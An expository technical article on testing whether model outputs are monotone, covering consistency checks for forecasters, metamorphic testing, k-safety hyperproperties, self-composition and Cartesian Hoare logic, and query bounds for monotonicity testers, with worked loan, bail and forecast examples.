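# Testing whether model outputs are monotone: consistency checks for forecasts, scores and decisions

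## What a monotonicity check is

A monotonicity check tests a predictor, such as a language model or a bank's credit-scoring program, by changing an input in a known order and checking whether the output moves in the required direction or stays the same. The tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs. Suppose a model forecasts that the men's 100 m world record will be 9.50 seconds in 2028 and 9.55 seconds in 2032. Unless a record is annulled, the record time can only fall or stay the same, so at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

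The check does give a lower bound on the error before either year arrives. The true record for 2032 can't be slower than the true record for 2028, but the forecast for 2032 is 0.05 s slower than the forecast for 2028. The two errors therefore add up to at least 0.05 s, so at least one of them is 0.025 s or more.

### The general form

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this reasoning a general form. They had in mind models whose answers people cannot grade, for instance a chess engine stronger than any human player, or a forecaster of events that have not happened yet. Write f for the model, x₁, x₂, … for the inputs and y₁, y₂, … for the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, which exist even if the tester does not know them. A consistency rule consists of a relation P among inputs, which a person can verify, and a relation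 Q that must hold among the correct answers whenever P holds among the inputs. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For the sprint record, P is "both questions ask for the record, and the first names the earlier year", and Q is "the first answer is at least as large as the second".

A short proof by contradiction shows that a broken rule implies a wrong answer. Suppose P holds and every output is correct. Then the outputs are the true answers, so Q must hold among them. If Q fails, at least one output is incorrect. The proof uses no fact about how the model works, so it applies to a black-box model, which the tester can query but not look inside. A single counterexample (a concrete set of inputs, usually a pair, whose outputs break the required order) is enough to show that at least one output is wrong. Proving that no counterexample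 exists is much harder for most rules.

Many rules fit the scheme. A chess engine should give the same evaluation to a position and to its mirror image with the colours swapped, and the probabilities of an event and of its negation should sum to one. Monotonicity is the case where Q is an inequality. A violation always involves two outputs, so monotonicity is a "2-safety" property in the terminology of program verification.

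"Wrong" needs a careful definition for probabilities, because a 30% forecast that an event will happen by 2027 matches neither possible outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore require a rule to hold for every possible set of outcomes and also for the forecasts of any world model that accounts accurately for chance. The rule that an event can't be less likely by a later deadline meets this requirement. Every future in which the event has happened by 2027 is also one in which it has happened by 2030, so no way of weighting the possible futures makes the later deadline less likely. If a model answers 30% for 2027 and 25% for 2030, no single view of the future could produce both answers.

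### Monotone functions and partial orders

A function from numbers to numbers is monotone if it never reverses direction. It is non-decreasing if a ≤ b always gives f(a) ≤ f(b), and non-increasing if a ≤ b always gives f(a) ≥ f(b). Postage is a non-decreasing function of weight because a heavier parcel never costs less to send, though it may cost the same as a lighter one in the same weight band. Both definitions allow flat stretches, so a model that forecasts an unchanged record for 2032 does not violate monotonicity by doing so.

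Any two different years can be put in order, but many inputs can't always be ordered this way. Suppose a defendant is described by two numbers, prior felonies and prior misdemeanours. The record (2, 3) is worse than (1, 3) because it has more felonies and the same number of misdemeanours. But neither (2, 0) nor (1, 5) is worse in this sense, because the first has more felonies and the second has more misdemeanours. This kind of order is called a partial order. It is a relation "≤" under which every item is ≤ itself, two different items are never each ≤ the other, and a ≤ b and b ≤ c together imply a ≤ c, but some pairs may have no order. A monotone function on such a set only has to respect the order of comparable pairs, so if a model frees the (2, 0) defendant and holds the (1, 5) defendant, or the reverse, those two decisions don't violate monotonicity.

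A monotonicity check needs inputs that can be ranked against each other. Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 suspects from a dataset of US criminal cases and created ten variants of each, five with a better record and five with a worse one. Each variant changed one or two of four attributes: the severity of the charge and the numbers of prior crimes, juvenile misdemeanours and juvenile felonies. When two attributes changed, both changes improved the record or both worsened it, so the variant could still be ranked against the original. The outputs need an order as well. The model could recommend bail, refuse it or remain undecided. The experimenters counted a shift from refusal to "undecided" on a worse record as a violation, which amounts to ranking "undecided" between refusal and bail.

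### Where the order comes from

A numerical feature is the simplest source of an ordering between inputs, because it is clear which of two values is lower. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank's screening model. If the model denies a person a loan and that person's income then falls, it should still deny the loan. To check this, the tester copies the application and changes only the income, making it lower.

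A violation proves an error only if the true answer has to follow the expected order. Christakis and colleagues also tested the expectation that a predicted risk of reoffending should not go down as the number of felonies goes up. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because they thought it conceivable, if unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes one more would lower the real chance of reoffending. Their test is firmer because granting bail because a record got worse is unfair whatever the facts about reoffending. Christakis and colleagues left it to users to state the properties they care about, and a violation is useful to a user who holds the expectation even if it doesn't prove an error. A check is sound if every violation it reports proves an error. Fluri and colleagues mostly kept to rules that always hold, and accepted that they would find fewer faults as a result.

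Texts can also be ordered when one is a stronger or weaker version of another. Christakis and colleagues used hotel reviews with separate sections for what the guest liked and disliked. They appended a second guest's complaints to the first guest's and required that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. This changes many words at once, and the texts are ordered by what those words mean rather than by the size of a single number. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations for testing language software. Most require the output to stay the same, but some require it to change in a particular direction. Adding negative text should make the predicted sentiment more negative, and adding emphatic adverbs should make it stronger.

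An ordering based on the meaning of text is less certain than one based on numbers. The hotel test, for example, would be invalid if an appended "complaint" contained praise. When Cho and colleagues examined 937 reported violations by hand, they judged only around 60% to be real faults. That figure covers all the relations they tested, most of which were not directional, so it is only a rough guide to how often text-based checks report false violations, and does not measure monotonicity checks specifically.

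In forecasting, the order usually comes from a date or a threshold in the question. Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions and asked the model each one for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, changing only the year. Even GPT-4, the stronger of the two models they tested, gave some sequences of forecasts that moved in the wrong direction. Thresholds work similarly, since a conflict that kills at least 1,000 people has also killed at least 100. Paleka and colleagues cover both dates and thresholds with one rule, called Consequence. If event A implies event B, the forecast for A may not exceed the forecast for B. The rule also applies to pairs of events that don't involve numbers. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so its chance of surviving the group stage must be at least as high as its chance of winning the cup.

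### Which way the output may move

The required direction depends on exactly what the question asks and is easy to get backwards. The last column gives invented answers that break each rule.

| Output | Change in the input | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record time (100 m) | later year | may not rise | 9.50 s for 2028, 9.55 s for 2032 |
| Record distance (long jump) | later year | may not fall | 9.00 m for 2028, 8.97 m for 2032 |
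| Cumulative count (people who have ever climbed Everest) | later year | may not fall | 9,000 by 2028, 8,500 by 2032 |
| Probability that an event has happened by a deadline | later deadline | may not fall | 30% by 2027, 25% by 2030 |
| Probability that it has not yet happened | later deadline | may not rise | 70% at 2027, 75% at 2030 |
| Probability that a quantity reaches a threshold | higher threshold | may not rise | 20% for at least 100 deaths, 25% for at least 1,000 |
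| Loan decision | lower income | may not turn from refusal to approval | refusal at $40,000, approval at $30,000 |
| Bail decision | worse criminal record | may not turn from refusal to release | refusal with one prior crime, release with two |
| Sentiment of a review | more complaints | may not become more positive | "negative" before, "positive" after |

The rows for "has happened" and "has not yet happened" express the same rule, since the two probabilities sum to one at every date. Checking both therefore doesn't provide two independent tests. The sprint record is easier to get wrong, because it supports questions with opposite directions. The forecast record time must not rise with the year, while the probability that someone has run under 9.50 s by that year must not fall.

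Whether a forecast should be monotone also depends on what "by" means. One question in the 2023 experiments was how many new medicines the FDA, the US drug regulator, will approve by a given year. If the answer is a running total from a fixed start, it cannot go down as the year gets later. But if it counts only the approvals in that year, a lower figure for 2036 than for 2032 is not a mistake. The probability that something happens within one particular year can also go up or down from one year to the next.

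Some models answer with a range. Fluri and colleagues consider a record forecast of 9.50 to 9.55 s for 2025, followed by one of 9.45 to 9.58 s for 2030. These forecasts clash, even though it is possible to pick a falling pair of numbers from them, such as 9.52 and then 9.50. The record in 2030 cannot be slower than the record in 2025, so any safe upper limit for 2025 is at least as safe for 2030, and there is no reason for the upper end of the range to rise. In their own experiments, Fluri and colleagues queried the model several times for each year and checked only the order of the medians, which is a weaker requirement than checking the order of whole ranges.

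### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers called tests of this sort "metamorphic" long before language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addressed what testers call the oracle problem, which is that many programs have no reliable way to tell whether an output is correct. The paper proposed building new tests from old ones and checking how the outputs relate.

One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network whose links run both ways. On a large network, a person can hardly confirm that a route of length 34 is the shortest. But the tester can ask for the route in the opposite direction, which must have the same length. The tester can also pick a point along the reported route and ask for the shortest distance from each end to that point. The two distances must sum to 34. Either test exposes the error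 in the faulty program they present.

A metamorphic test transforms an input and checks whether a known relation holds between the old and new outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. The tester chooses one or more source inputs, transforms them into follow-up inputs, runs the system on all of them, and checks the relation. Cho and colleagues define the relation as a rule that if one relation holds among the inputs, another must hold among the outputs, which is the P-implies-Q scheme in different notation. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing.

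The relation may be an equality or an inequality, sometimes depending on the form of the output. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a classifier that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative should give the same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". If the classifier returned a score instead, the natural relation would be a monotonicity check, with "excellent" scoring no lower than "good". Christakis and colleagues explain the technique with a clearer example from older software, in which loosening the conditions of a database query should not reduce the number of results.

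These checks are useful where ground truth is missing because the transformation supplies the standard of comparison. Nobody has to label anything, so the number of tests depends on computing cost, not on the supply of graders. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. In their experiments, comparison with human labels exposed more faults than the relations did, so a tester who has an answer key should use it, but a forecast of the 2032 sprint record has no answer key yet.

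### What a pass does not show

A model can pass the check with wrong answers. For example, forecasts of 8.50 s for 2028 and 8.40 s for 2032 pass, though both are absurd. The proof above shows only that correct answers respect the order. Chen and colleagues made the same point about programs that verify the output of other programs, where only rejection is conclusive. A pass also covers only the pairs that the tester tried.

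In the extreme case, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes every monotonicity check on probabilities, because its forecasts never change. Similarly, a judge who always refuses bail passes every check on how decisions change with a defendant's criminal record. But the 50% forecasts carry no information about the future. Their Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, is always 0.25, because each forecast is 0.5 away from the outcome. Lower scores are better, and Paleka and colleagues treat 0.25 as the level of random guessing.

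Some other consistency rules also fail to detect the constant forecaster. It satisfies seven of the ten that Paleka and colleagues use, including the one for negation, since 50% and 50% sum to one. It violates the rules that add or multiply forecasts in a way that a constant 50% cannot satisfy. The probability of "A or B" should equal the probability of A plus the probability of "B but not A", but the constant forecaster gives 50% for "A or B" and 100% for the sum. The probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both, but it gives 25% for the product and 50% for both.

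## Why two runs are needed: k-safety properties

A bank can catch some faults in a loan program from a single decision. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a loan to anyone with no income. A program that approves one such applicant has broken the rule. Detecting a violation of monotonicity in income takes two decisions. A monotone program may refuse an applicant at $40,000 or approve one at $30,000, but it may not do both if the applications are otherwise the same.

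A single run can't show that a program is not monotone. If the program returns y for input x, a program that returns y for every input would have behaved identically in that run, and it is monotone because its output never changes. Two runs are always enough to show a violation. If a program f is not monotone, there are inputs a ≤ b with f(a) > f(b), and running f on both reveals this. Finding such a pair may take many more runs.

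### Hyperproperties and the definition of k-safety

In program verification, a trace is the sequence of states that a program passes through during a run. For a loan program, the trace can be as short as an application followed by a decision. A safety property forbids some "bad thing" from happening in any trace. The bad thing must be something that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. For example, if a program must not write to the network after reading a file, the forbidden write is visible as soon as it occurs, and no later step can undo it.

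*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) extended this theory to requirements that can't be checked by looking at one trace at a time. One of its examples from computer security is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance see. An observer can't tell from one trace whether the low-clearance users would have seen something different without those commands, and so has to compare it with another trace.

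Clarkson and Schneider therefore treat a system as the set of all traces it can produce, and define a hyperproperty as a set of such sets, namely all the systems that meet a requirement. "Monotone in income" is a hyperproperty because it picks out the loan programs whose decisions, taken together, follow the order of incomes.

The bad thing then becomes a finite set of finite traces. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every system T that violates it has a set M of at most k finite traces such that

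- each trace in M is the beginning of some trace of T, and
- every system with this set of beginnings among its traces also violates the hyperproperty.

The last condition means that further runs can't undo the violation. For monotonicity, M contains the run on a and the run on b. Any system that produces both runs violates monotonicity, whatever it does on other inputs. When k = 1, the definition reduces to ordinary safety.

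Some requirements need a larger k. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never reveal all of them across its runs. If each run reveals one share, it takes k runs to show that the secret has leaked. Sousa and Dillig, in *Cartesian Hoare Logic for Verifying k-Safety Properties*, discuss a common case, the comparison functions that programmers write for sorting. If a function ranks a above b and b above c, it must also rank a above c, and it takes three runs to show a failure. They found a function for sorting poker hands on Stack Overflow that broke this rule because it compared a full house with three of a kind incorrectly. Programs that use a faulty comparison function can crash or lose items from their collections.

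2-safety is slightly older than the general definition. Clarkson and Schneider credit it to Tachio Terauchi and Alexander Aiken, who in 2005 informally described a 2-safety property as one that an observer can refute with two finite traces. Their version covered only deterministic programs and ignored runs that never end. It covers a loan program that always returns the same decision for the same application, but not a language model whose answer to the same question varies.

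### Self-composition: turning two runs into one

Most verification tools were built for properties of single runs. Self-composition lets them handle pairs by making a larger program out of two copies of the original. One run of the larger program then contains two runs of the original. Take this invented loan rule, which compares an applicant's yearly repayment with a limit that depends on income:

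```
approve(income, repayment):
    limit = 0.40 * income
    if income >= 50000:
        limit = 0.30 * income
    return repayment <= limit
```

The rule passes the one-run test. At zero income the limit is zero, so the program refuses any loan with a positive repayment. To test monotonicity, the tester makes two copies and gives the variables of each copy their own names, so that the copies can't interfere with each other. The tester then assumes that the inputs are in order, runs both copies, and asserts that the outputs are in order too:

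```
assume income1 <= income2 and repayment1 == repayment2
approved1 = approve(income1, repayment1)
approved2 = approve(income2, repayment2)
assert not (approved1 and not approved2)
```

The assertion fails if the decision is approval at the lower income and refusal at the higher one. A single run of this four-line program can violate it, so it is now an ordinary safety property.

Each copy can take either branch of the "if", which gives four cases. If both incomes are below $50,000, both limits are 40% of income, so the higher earner has at least as high a limit and the assertion holds. The same goes for two incomes of $50,000 or more, with 30% in place of 40%. The assumption rules out the case where only income1 reaches $50,000. That leaves income1 below $50,000 and income2 at or above it, where the assertion fails whenever

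0.30 × income2 < repayment ≤ 0.40 × income1.

For a repayment of $18,000, incomes of $49,000 and $50,000 form a failing pair. The program approves the loan at $49,000, where the limit is $19,600, but refuses it at $50,000, where the limit is $15,000. By the inequality, the lower income in any failing pair must be above $37,500 and the higher one below about $66,667. If the fourth line instead set the limit to the larger of $20,000 and 30% of income, the inequality would have no solutions and the program would be monotone in income.

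Clarkson and Schneider proved that this reduction works for any k-safety hyperproperty. A system satisfies the hyperproperty exactly when k copies of the system, run in parallel, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to neural networks by duplicating the network's graph and giving the pair of copies to a verifier designed for single runs.

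A test of monotonicity in one feature must hold the other features equal. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write monotonicity in a form that existing verifiers can check. A small helper network takes two arbitrary inputs and sorts their values of the chosen feature with a minimum and a maximum, and a second helper compares the outputs. As written, their definition orders the chosen feature but leaves the others free. If the chosen feature is income, two inputs with the same income count as ordered in both directions, so their outputs must be equal, and the output can depend only on income. The condition "repayment1 == repayment2" prevents this in the loan example. Without it, the tester would report a violation if the program approved a $10,000 repayment on a $40,000 income and refused a $30,000 repayment on a $60,000 income.

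### Proving that no failing pair exists

For the repaired loan rule, checking four cases by hand amounts to a proof. Longer programs need a systematic method. The classical one is Hoare logic, which works with statements of the form {Φ} S {Ψ}: if the condition Φ holds before the program S runs and S finishes, then Ψ holds afterwards. Sousa and Dillig extended these statements to k runs of the same program and called the result Cartesian Hoare logic. In their notation, with subscripts for the runs, monotonicity is

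‖x₂ ≤ x₁‖ f(x) ‖ret₂ ≤ ret₁‖,

where "ret" is the value that the function returns. If the inputs of the two runs are in order, the returned values are in order as well.

Their rules are sound, so whatever they prove is true. They are also relatively complete, which means they could prove every true statement about k runs if they had an oracle that could settle every ordinary Hoare statement. No such oracle exists in practice. Descartes, the tool Sousa and Dillig built for Java programs, generates candidate facts about loops from a set of templates, so it may fail to prove a property that holds.

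The logic improves on plain self-composition because it doesn't have to treat the copies as one long program. It can drop combinations of branches that the assumption rules out, like the impossible case in the loan example, before analysing the code inside them. It can also move through the loops of several runs in step. In one example, which compares two lists item by item, the proof then needs only the fact that both runs have reached the same position, rather than a statement about every earlier item in the lists.

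All of this requires the program's code or, for a neural network, its weights. With a black-box model, a tester can apply the same assumption and assertion only to particular pairs of runs.

### How monotonicity differs from robustness and fairness

Two well-known requirements for machine-learning models have the same two-run structure. Robustness requires that a small change in the input, such as slightly altered pixels, does not change the classification. Individual fairness requires that a protected attribute, such as race, makes no difference to the decision. Finkbeiner's overview of the field, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), lists robustness among the requirements that can't be judged from individual runs.

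| Property | Inputs to compare | Requirement on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | a ≤ b | f(a) ≤ f(b) |
| Global robustness | a and b within distance ε | same class |
| Individual fairness | different protected attribute, otherwise within distance ε | same class |
| Lipschitz continuity | any a and b | difference at most K times the distance between a and b |

Researchers test local robustness more often than global properties. Local robustness concerns only the neighbourhood of one chosen input. Boetius and Leue point out that the tester then knows which class to expect, so a single run on a nearby input can reveal a violation. With a global property, both inputs are free to vary and the tester has no expected class to compare against, so a counterexample must be a pair of inputs.

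Monotonicity compares inputs by order, while robustness compares them by closeness. Closeness has no direction, and it doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, since many small steps can add up to a large difference. As a result, the strictest form of global robustness can force a model to treat all inputs alike. If a loan program must give the same decision to any two applicants whose incomes differ by $1,000 or less, the decision at $0 must equal the decision at $1,000, which must equal the decision at $2,000, and so on for every income. Boetius and Leue note this consequence and discuss ways to loosen the requirement, such as allowing small changes in the score. Athavale and colleagues apply the requirement only to pairs where the model's confidence in at least one of the two classifications is above a threshold.

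Monotonicity needs no such exception. A program that refuses everyone with an income below $50,000 and approves everyone else is monotone, even though it treats incomes of $49,999 and $50,000 differently. A credit score that dips slightly as income rises violates monotonicity but may still satisfy a Lipschitz limit. Passing one of these tests is therefore not evidence of passing the other.

### Chains of forecasts

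Checking a forecaster's answers to the same question for five successive years requires only k = 2, because any failure can be shown with two of the five answers. Suppose the forecasts f₁ to f₅ must not fall. There are ten pairs to compare, but checking the four adjacent pairs is enough. The change from one year to any later year is the sum of the year-to-year changes in between, so if none of those is a fall, their sum isn't a fall either. For n forecasts, n − 1 comparisons replace n(n − 1)/2.

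This shortcut depends on exact comparisons. Testers often want to ignore small reversals, which may be due to rounding, and accept any fall of up to 0.05, say. Consider these probabilities for an event by five successive deadlines:

0.50, 0.46, 0.42, 0.38, 0.34.

Each adjacent fall is 0.04, so all four comparisons pass. Yet the six non-adjacent pairs all exceed the 0.05 tolerance, with falls of 0.08, 0.12 or, from the first deadline to the last, 0.16. In general, a tolerance of δ between neighbours permits a total fall of up to (n − 1)δ across n deadlines, which is 0.20 here. As in the robustness example, this happens because "no more than 0.05 lower" is not transitive, while "no lower" is.

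It is better to compare all ten pairs than to set a stricter tolerance for neighbours. To keep the total fall within 0.05, the tolerance for neighbours would have to be 0.0125, and the check would then reject a forecast with a single fall of 0.04. Comparing all pairs needs no extra queries because the five answers are already there. Comparing each forecast with the highest earlier one gives the same verdict with only four comparisons. In the example, the third forecast fails because it is 0.08 below the first.

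### Models whose answers vary

So far we have assumed that each input has one output. Athavale and colleagues explicitly assume that the input alone determines the run. Many language models don't meet this assumption, because they generate words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

A reversed pair of sprint records still proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, however the model arrived at them. But it doesn't settle questions about the model's usual behaviour, such as whether its mean answer is monotone.

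Suppose a model is asked for the probability that some event happens by 2027 or by 2030, and for either year it answers 20% or 40% with equal chances. Its mean answer is 30% for both years, which is monotone. If the tester asks each question once, the chance of getting 40% for 2027 and 20% for 2030 is one in four. Asking each question ten times makes a misleading result much less likely, but the model could still answer 40% every time for 2027 and 20% every time for 2030. The chance of that is about one in a million, and no fixed number of queries brings it to zero. So "the mean output is monotone" is not a k-safety property for any k.

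Clarkson and Schneider reach the same conclusion about a different average. They consider a requirement that a system's mean response time over all its runs stay below one second. However many slow runs an observer has seen, the system might also have enough quick runs to bring the mean down. They therefore classify the requirement as hyperliveness, the term for hyperproperties that no finite set of observations can show to be violated. A maximum response time for every run would be an ordinary safety property, since one slow run violates it. Their mean is over the possible response times, regardless of how often each occurs, so the parallel with a randomly sampled model isn't exact. The argument still applies, because any finite batch of answers could have come from a model with correctly ordered means.

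They also describe an exception, in which a requirement about probabilities can be a safety hyperproperty if the traces record the probabilities themselves and the system has finitely many states. The equivalent forecaster would be a model that reveals its exact probability of giving each answer from a finite list, such as the whole percentages from 0 to 100. A tester could then calculate both means, and a reversal would prove that the model violates the requirement.

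A tester who has only sampled answers needs a statistical test. Suppose that 25 answers for 2027 average 34%, 25 answers for 2030 average 28%, and the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/25), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 6-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors. If the true means were equal, a reversal at least this large would occur in about 2% of such experiments. With only five answers to each question, it would occur in about 18%. The result is evidence of a violation with a stated risk of error, which more samples can reduce but not remove.

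Another option is to fix the random choices in advance. If the tester can set the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, each run is repeatable, and finitely many runs can refute a claim about the total over a fixed list of seeds. Christakis and colleagues do this in a simulated moon landing, where they compare ten games from one starting position with ten from an easier one, which gives a 20-safety property.

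## How many queries it takes to detect a violation

Two queries are enough to prove that a function is not monotone, but the tester has to find the right two, which in the worst case means querying every input. Suppose a model's answers are in order for 999 of 1,000 dates, and its answer for the remaining date is out of order. A tester who skips that date sees no violation, so ruling out every violation takes all 1,000 queries.

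Property testing therefore involves an easier task, distinguishing monotone functions from those that are far from monotone. A function's distance to monotonicity is the smallest share of its outputs that must change to make it monotone. If a model gives probabilities of 20%, 25%, 60%, 30% and 35% for five successive deadlines, lowering the 60% to 30% makes the sequence monotone, so its distance is 1/5. A function is ε-far from monotone if its distance is at least ε. A tester must accept every monotone function and reject every ε-far function, in each case with probability at least 2/3. It may accept or reject functions in between. The testers described below reject only when they find a counterexample, so they never reject a monotone function, and repeating them reduces the risk of missing a violation.

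Distance is the fraction of outputs that would have to change to make the sequence monotone, regardless of the size of the falls. The forecasts 50%, 49.9%, 49.8%, 49.7% and 49.6% have a distance of 4/5, though they fall by only 0.4 points in total. The earlier sequence, which contains a 30-point fall, has a distance of 1/5.

### Two lists that defeat simple checks

The obvious way to look for a counterexample is to compare random pairs, but the result depends on how the tester picks them. Take a list of n numbers that should never fall, and suppose it reads

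n/2 + 1, …, n, 1, …, n/2.

For n = 1,000, the list runs from 501 to 1,000 and then from 1 to 500. Only one adjacent pair is out of order, the 1,000 followed by the 1. But the distance is 1/2, because every number in the first half is larger than every number in the second, so all the numbers in at least one half must change. A random adjacent pair has a 1 in 999 chance of being out of order. Two random positions from the whole list are out of order whenever they fall in different halves, which happens just over half the time. The chance that none of ten such pairs is out of order is about 1 in 1,000.

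The opposite happens with

2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, n, n − 1.

The distance is again 1/2, since one value in each swapped pair has to change. About half of the adjacent pairs are out of order, so a few adjacent checks will find one. But only 500 of the 499,500 pairs of positions are out of order, so a random pair has a 1 in 999 chance of being one of them. A two-thirds chance of finding one takes about 1,100 random pairs, more work than reading all 1,000 values. Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) warn in *Spot-Checkers* that badly unsorted lists can pass either kind of check.

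Checking both adjacent pairs and random pairs can still miss a large violation. If we divide the numbers from 1 to 1,024 into blocks of 16 and swap neighbouring blocks in pairs, the list begins with 17 to 32, then 1 to 16, then 49 to 64. Half the values would have to change to make the list increasing, but only 3.1% of adjacent pairs and 1.6% of all pairs are out of order. On longer lists, with a suitable block size, both shares shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a good tester has to compare positions at many different distances.

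### The binary-search tester

Ergün and colleagues wanted to check the output of a sorting program without reading all of it. One of their testers uses binary search, the method of finding a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain the word. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random position i and read its value.
2. Search for that value as if the list were in order. Compare it with the middle value, go left if it is no larger and right if it is larger, and repeat in the remaining half.
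3. Reject if the search does not end at position i.

If values repeat, the tester breaks ties by position. Each comparison halves the list, so a search takes at most 1 + ⌈log₂ n⌉ queries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 11 queries for 1,000 values and 21 for a million.

In the list 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, the fourth position counts as the middle, so a search for the 2 starts by comparing it with the 8. Because 2 is smaller than 8, the search goes left, away from the 2, and the tester rejects. The counterexample is the 8 that comes before the 2. The tester rejects for every starting position in the second half of this list, and for seven of the eight starting positions in the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7.

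The method works in general because the values at good positions are always in order, where a position is good if the search for its value ends there. The searches for the values at two good positions i < j start out the same and separate at some middle value v, where the search for i goes left and the search for j goes right, so f(i) ≤ v ≤ f(j). Changing only the values at the other positions would therefore make the whole list monotone. So if the list is ε-far from monotone, at least a share ε of its positions are not good, and a single search for the value at a random position finds a fault with probability at least ε.

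For ε = 0.1, eleven searches give more than a two-thirds chance of detecting a violation, because 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31. They take at most 121 queries for a list of 1,000 values and 231 for a list of a million.

A tester can send all its queries in one batch and compare the answers afterwards. Goldreich (2016) explains why in *Lecture Notes on Testing Monotonicity*: the starting position determines which middle values a correct search would visit.

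### Why no tester does much better

Ergün and colleagues also proved that a tester that only compares values needs on the order of log n queries. *On the strength of comparisons in property testing* (Fischer, 2001) extended this lower bound to all testers, so using the actual values or choosing queries based on earlier answers gives no advantage in the worst case. *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (Belovs, 2018) then settled the dependence on ε by showing that the number of queries needed is log(εn)/ε, up to a constant factor.

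Both lists above are extreme cases of a construction that Belovs uses. It starts with an ordered list of n = 2ᵏ values and swaps neighbouring blocks of one size, chosen from the k sizes 1, 2, 4, …, n/2. Size n/2 gives the first list and size 1 gives the second. Two positions are out of order only if they lie in the two blocks of one swapped pair, so any pair of positions can reveal a swap at only one block size. Belovs shows that comparing q positions can reveal swaps at no more than q − 1 block sizes. A list of 1,024 values has ten possible sizes, so if the size is picked at random, a tester who compares six positions has at most a 50% chance of finding a reversal. Belovs also randomises the values so that the tester can't identify the swap from the numbers themselves.

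Detecting a violation takes fewer queries when there are few possible outputs. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and a yes may not be followed by a no later in the list. If a tenth of the answers have to change to satisfy this rule, there is a point in the list where the yeses before it and the noes after it each make up at least a twentieth of all answers. A random sample of 36 positions includes one of each, and therefore a violation, with a probability of more than two-thirds, however long the list is. For t different outputs, Belovs reports a tester by Pallavoor and colleagues whose query count grows like (log t)/ε. A forecaster that answers in whole percentages has only 101 possible outputs, so beyond some point adding more deadlines doesn't increase the number of queries needed.

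### Many yes/no features

Suppose a loan program uses d yes/no features, such as having a job or having repaid an earlier loan, and a yes on any of them should never hurt the applicant. There are 2ᵈ possible applications, or 1,048,576 for twenty features, and in many pairs neither application is at least as strong on every feature. In *Testing Monotonicity*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues (2000) studied a simple test that picks a random application, changes one random feature and compares the two decisions. It is called the "edge tester" because, if the applications are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, the two being compared are joined by an edge.

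Goldreich and colleagues proved that if the distance to monotonicity is ε, at least a share ε/d of the edges must be reversed. Their proof repairs the function one feature at a time, swapping the decisions for any two applications that differ only in that feature and have decisions in the wrong order. Sorting along one feature never increases the number of reversed edges along another. After d rounds the function is monotone, and the repairs have changed at most two outputs for each edge that was reversed at the start. The cube has d × 2ᵈ⁻¹ edges. If a share ρ of them was reversed, the repairs changed at most ρ × d × 2ᵈ outputs, so ε is at most ρd.

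With twenty features and ε = 0.1, at least 0.5% of the edges are reversed. Checking 220 random edges takes 440 queries and has about a two-thirds chance of finding a reversed one.

The tester needs to choose the inputs. Goldreich and colleagues showed that for small ε, a tester who sees only random examples needs about √(2ᵈ/ε) of them. For twenty features and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 10,000, ignoring the constant factor. Two random applications with twenty features are comparable only about 0.6% of the time. A bank's file of past decisions is therefore a poor substitute for running the program on altered applications.

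The edge tester is slow on a program that approves exactly those applicants who lack the first feature. Its distance from monotone is 1/2, but only one edge in d changes the first feature. Adding about √d features at once includes the first feature with probability about 1/√d, as Goldreich notes. However, if the program approves applicants with an odd number of features, about half of all edges are reversed, but a larger step that adds an even number of features never changes the decision.

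As with ordered lists, the remedy is to mix step sizes, here 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Khot, Minzer and Safra proved in 2015 that such a tester needs about √d/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d/ε for the edge tester. For 10,000 features, √d is only 100, but for twenty features and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 450 queries for the mixed tester and 200 for the edge tester. If we ignore the omitted factors, mixing step sizes needs fewer queries only when d is greater than 1/ε².

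In *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) nearly ruled out the possibility that a tester could do better by adapting to earlier answers. They proved that for any constant c > 0 there is a fixed ε for which every tester needs on the order of d^(1/2 − c) queries. The best earlier lower bound for adaptive testers was about d^(1/3). Their hard examples divide the inputs into many small regions, where the output depends on one secret feature that raises it in some regions and lowers it in others. To detect a violation, a tester must compare two inputs in the same region that differ in the secret feature. Changing many more than √d features at once usually leads out of the region, so trying all d features takes many queries.

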